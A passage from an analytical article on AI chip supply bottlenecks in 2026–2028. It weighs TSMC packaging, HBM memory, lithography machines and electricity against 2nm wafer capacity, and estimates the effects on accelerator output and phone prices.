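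C.C. Wei was much less reassuring on TSMC's July earnings call. He said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, because it would help customers use more of TSMC's wafers. An analyst had asked about Intel as a competitive threat, which gave Wei a reason to sound relaxed about losing packaging orders, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how much TSMC was limiting its customers. Chen also reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply.

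The two accounts can both be right. A 10% shortfall in packaging would still limit a customer that had all the wafers and memory it needed. Chiam and colleagues thought TSMC was deliberately matching its packaging capacity to its supply of 3nm wafers, since extra packaging capacity would stand idle. If so, small planning errors could make either wafers or packaging the limit for a few months. Packaging is less likely to stay the limit for years, because customers can also use Intel, ASE or Amkor for it.

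Memory is harder to replace. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Epoch AI found that the four big designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and it expected the bottleneck to last through 2027.

Each new accelerator also tends to need more HBM. According to Chiam and colleagues, Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. If the HBM supply doubled while Nvidia switched completely from Rubin to Rubin Ultra, Nvidia could make only about half as many accelerators. Each would do more computing, so total computing would fall by less than half or might even rise.

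Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and the ratio is heading toward four. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if consumer device sales fell by a quarter, the DRAM this freed would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Their figure is in bits. Because a wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of DRAM, the freed wafers would supply only about 20–27% of that demand. In SemiAnalysis's more likely case, a 10–15% fall in consumer sales, they would supply 8–16%.

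The same figures give a rough ceiling on AI chip output. They imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 4.3 billion gigabytes. That is enough memory for about 15 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, the amount in Nvidia's B300. If memory makers couldn't meet all of that demand, the industry made fewer accelerators than that.

Prices also suggest that memory is the limit. Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, reported in November that Intel's Lip-Bu Tan said memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might not get supply even then. Micron's first new factory in Idaho won't start wafers until about mid-2027. TSMC's reported price increases are tiny by comparison, but TSMC deliberately holds prices down, so the difference understates the wafer shortage. HBM was also selling under earlier contracts in the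 spring, and its price had risen less than that of ordinary DRAM.

Samsung has reportedly sold most of its memory output through 2029 (Shaik, 2026), though the article's headline, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked*, leaves out "most", much as some versions of the TSMC story left out "nearing". As with TSMC, the report is hard to interpret without knowing what customers would owe if they cancelled. Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix. Those offers are better evidence of need, because a customer that has paid for a factory can't cancel cheaply.

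These sources disagree about which input was scarcest in 2026, but none of them thought it was 2nm wafers. In March, SemiAnalysis said 3nm wafers were scarcest and expected memory to be next. Epoch in May and TechSoda in July thought memory was scarcest, while Wei named packaging. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, and a designer with plenty of wafers will face a different shortage from one with plenty of memory.

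### Machines, small parts and electricity

According to a SemiWiki forum post, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued in March that ASML's most advanced lithography machines would be the next bottleneck. Manufacturers need them to make both processors and advanced memory, so a shortage would slow both TSMC and the memory companies. In September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) also said equipment shortages threatened expansion plans.

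A shortage of ASML's machines is unlikely to have limited computing in 2026, because a fab needs them long before it delivers chips. The supply of machines matters more for 2028. If ASML can't deliver enough, newspapers will probably report a shortage of 2nm wafers or memory, although the underlying cause will be the shortage of machines.

Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay accelerators. Ramachandran told Reuters that lasers and printed circuit boards were in short supply. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that by October AMD and Nvidia were investing in packaging, testing and substrates, the small boards that chips sit on. Wei said in July that power-management chips for data centers were scarce. TSMC makes those chips on processes that are decades old, so a shortage of some of the least advanced chips in an AI server could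 delay the whole server.

Electricity was probably not the industry's main limit in 2026, though it certainly was for some sites. In February, *Chips or energy* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought chips were the constraint at the time and energy was likely to become the constraint by 2027. *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (Li, 2026) described growing pressure in August on grids, cooling and backup batteries. TSMC checked American data centers in October and found them well supplied, but builders had reportedly started only half of those due to open in 2026.

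A power shortage would not make 2nm chips less important, because cloud companies short of power would want to replace their 3nm chips sooner with 2nm ones, which use less power.

### Why 2nm could become the limit by 2028

AI chip designers are about to move to 2nm at roughly the same time, much as they moved to 3nm in 2026. AMD is first, and Google and Amazon will reportedly follow in late 2027 and Nvidia in 2028. During the move to 3nm, demand grew much faster than TSMC had planned for.

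CPUs will add to the demand for 2nm wafers. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software, need CPUs for much of that work. Wei told analysts in July that agents were causing a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centers, and AMD's next server processor is on N2. Accelerators and CPUs will also compete with phones. Chiam and colleagues thought the 3nm shortage was pushing phone companies to 2nm sooner, which eases the shortage at 3nm but tightens supply at 2nm.

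TSMC would have fewer ways to respond to a shortage at 2nm than at 3nm, where it can convert older machines. Its new 3nm fabs and the memory companies' new factories should ease the other shortages. 2nm wafers could then become the limit on AI computing even if their supply grew as planned.

Nvidia might reach that limit before its competitors. Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* describes Nvidia as the exclusive customer for A16. If that is right, Nvidia doesn't have to share A16 capacity, but its supply still depends on how quickly TSMC installs the extra equipment A16 needs.

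### Why it may not

The argument above depends on AI moving to 2nm quickly, and the 3nm figures can be used to estimate how quickly. If TSMC made 2 million 3nm wafers in 2026, AI used about 1.2 million of them and other chips used about 800,000. At 200,000 wafers a month, the lower estimate for 2028, TSMC would make 2.4 million 2nm wafers that year. If all of those other chips had moved to 2nm by then and still used 800,000 wafers, 1.6 million would be left for AI.

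| AI's demand for 3nm and 2nm wafers in 2028 | Share that could use 2nm before it ran short |
|---|---|
| 2.4 million, double the 2026 level | 67% |
| 3.6 million, triple | 44% |
| 4.8 million, four times | 33% |

If demand doubles, AI companies would run short only if two thirds of their wafers were 2nm. That share seems too high for 2028, since Feynman will be new that year and Nvidia reportedly plans to make some of its parts on 3nm. If demand quadruples, they would run short at one third, and 2nm could well be the limit. Growth that fast is plausible, because the calculation leaves out Blackwell's 5nm wafers, whose successors will need 3nm or 2nm, and because the four big designers' spending on chip components more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. On the other hand, TSMC has raised its planned 2nm capacity since the estimate of 200,000.

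Limited memory supply could keep demand for wafers at the lower end. A designer that can get memory for only twice as many accelerators would have little use for four times as many wafers. Most of the growth in component spending came from HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that memory had reached 63% of component spending by the end of 2025, compared with 13–14% for processor chips. Spending on memory rose partly because each accelerator uses more of it, so the increase doesn't imply the same growth in demand for wafers.

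AI companies could also outbid phone makers for 2nm wafers, as they did at 3nm. A phone company can use last year's processor for another year with little harm to most of its customers. If AI companies took half of the 800,000 wafers for other chips, their 2nm supply would rise from 1.6 million to 2 million.

2nm wafers are therefore unlikely to limit AI computing as a whole in 2027, when 3nm wafers, memory and packaging all look scarcer. By 2028 the chance looks closer to even, and it depends more on memory than on anything TSMC does. According to 郑, Wei said in October that he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, because customers were still raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

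### What buyers would notice

If 2nm becomes the limit, the newest accelerators will be scarce in 2028 while memory gets easier to find. AI computing would still grow quickly. TSMC planned to increase 2nm capacity by 70% a year even before it raised the target, 3nm chips would still sell, and each new generation does more work per wafer. Cloud companies would keep older accelerators running longer, and Samsung or Intel could charge more for any working 2nm wafers.

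If memory stays the limit, some 2nm reservations will exceed what customers need. Chip designers would delay orders or switch wafers to CPUs, and TSMC could offer earlier dates to companies it had turned away. Growth in AI computing would depend on memory companies' factory capacity, and adding more 2nm capacity at TSMC would contribute little to it. If power is the limit instead, finished accelerators would sit in storage.

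In either case, a 2nm shortage would hurt phone and PC buyers by keeping the newest processors in the most expensive models for longer. PC makers might have an especially hard time. Wccftech reported that Intel and AMD were already getting far less 3nm capacity for consumer products than AI customers were.

But a phone chip's share of a 2nm wafer costs about $52, so a 20% increase would add only about $10. If memory prices rose as much as Tan described, memory that used to cost a phone maker, say, $20 would cost $120–140. Most phone buyers will notice the AI boom through higher memory prices long before they notice a shortage of 2nm wafers.
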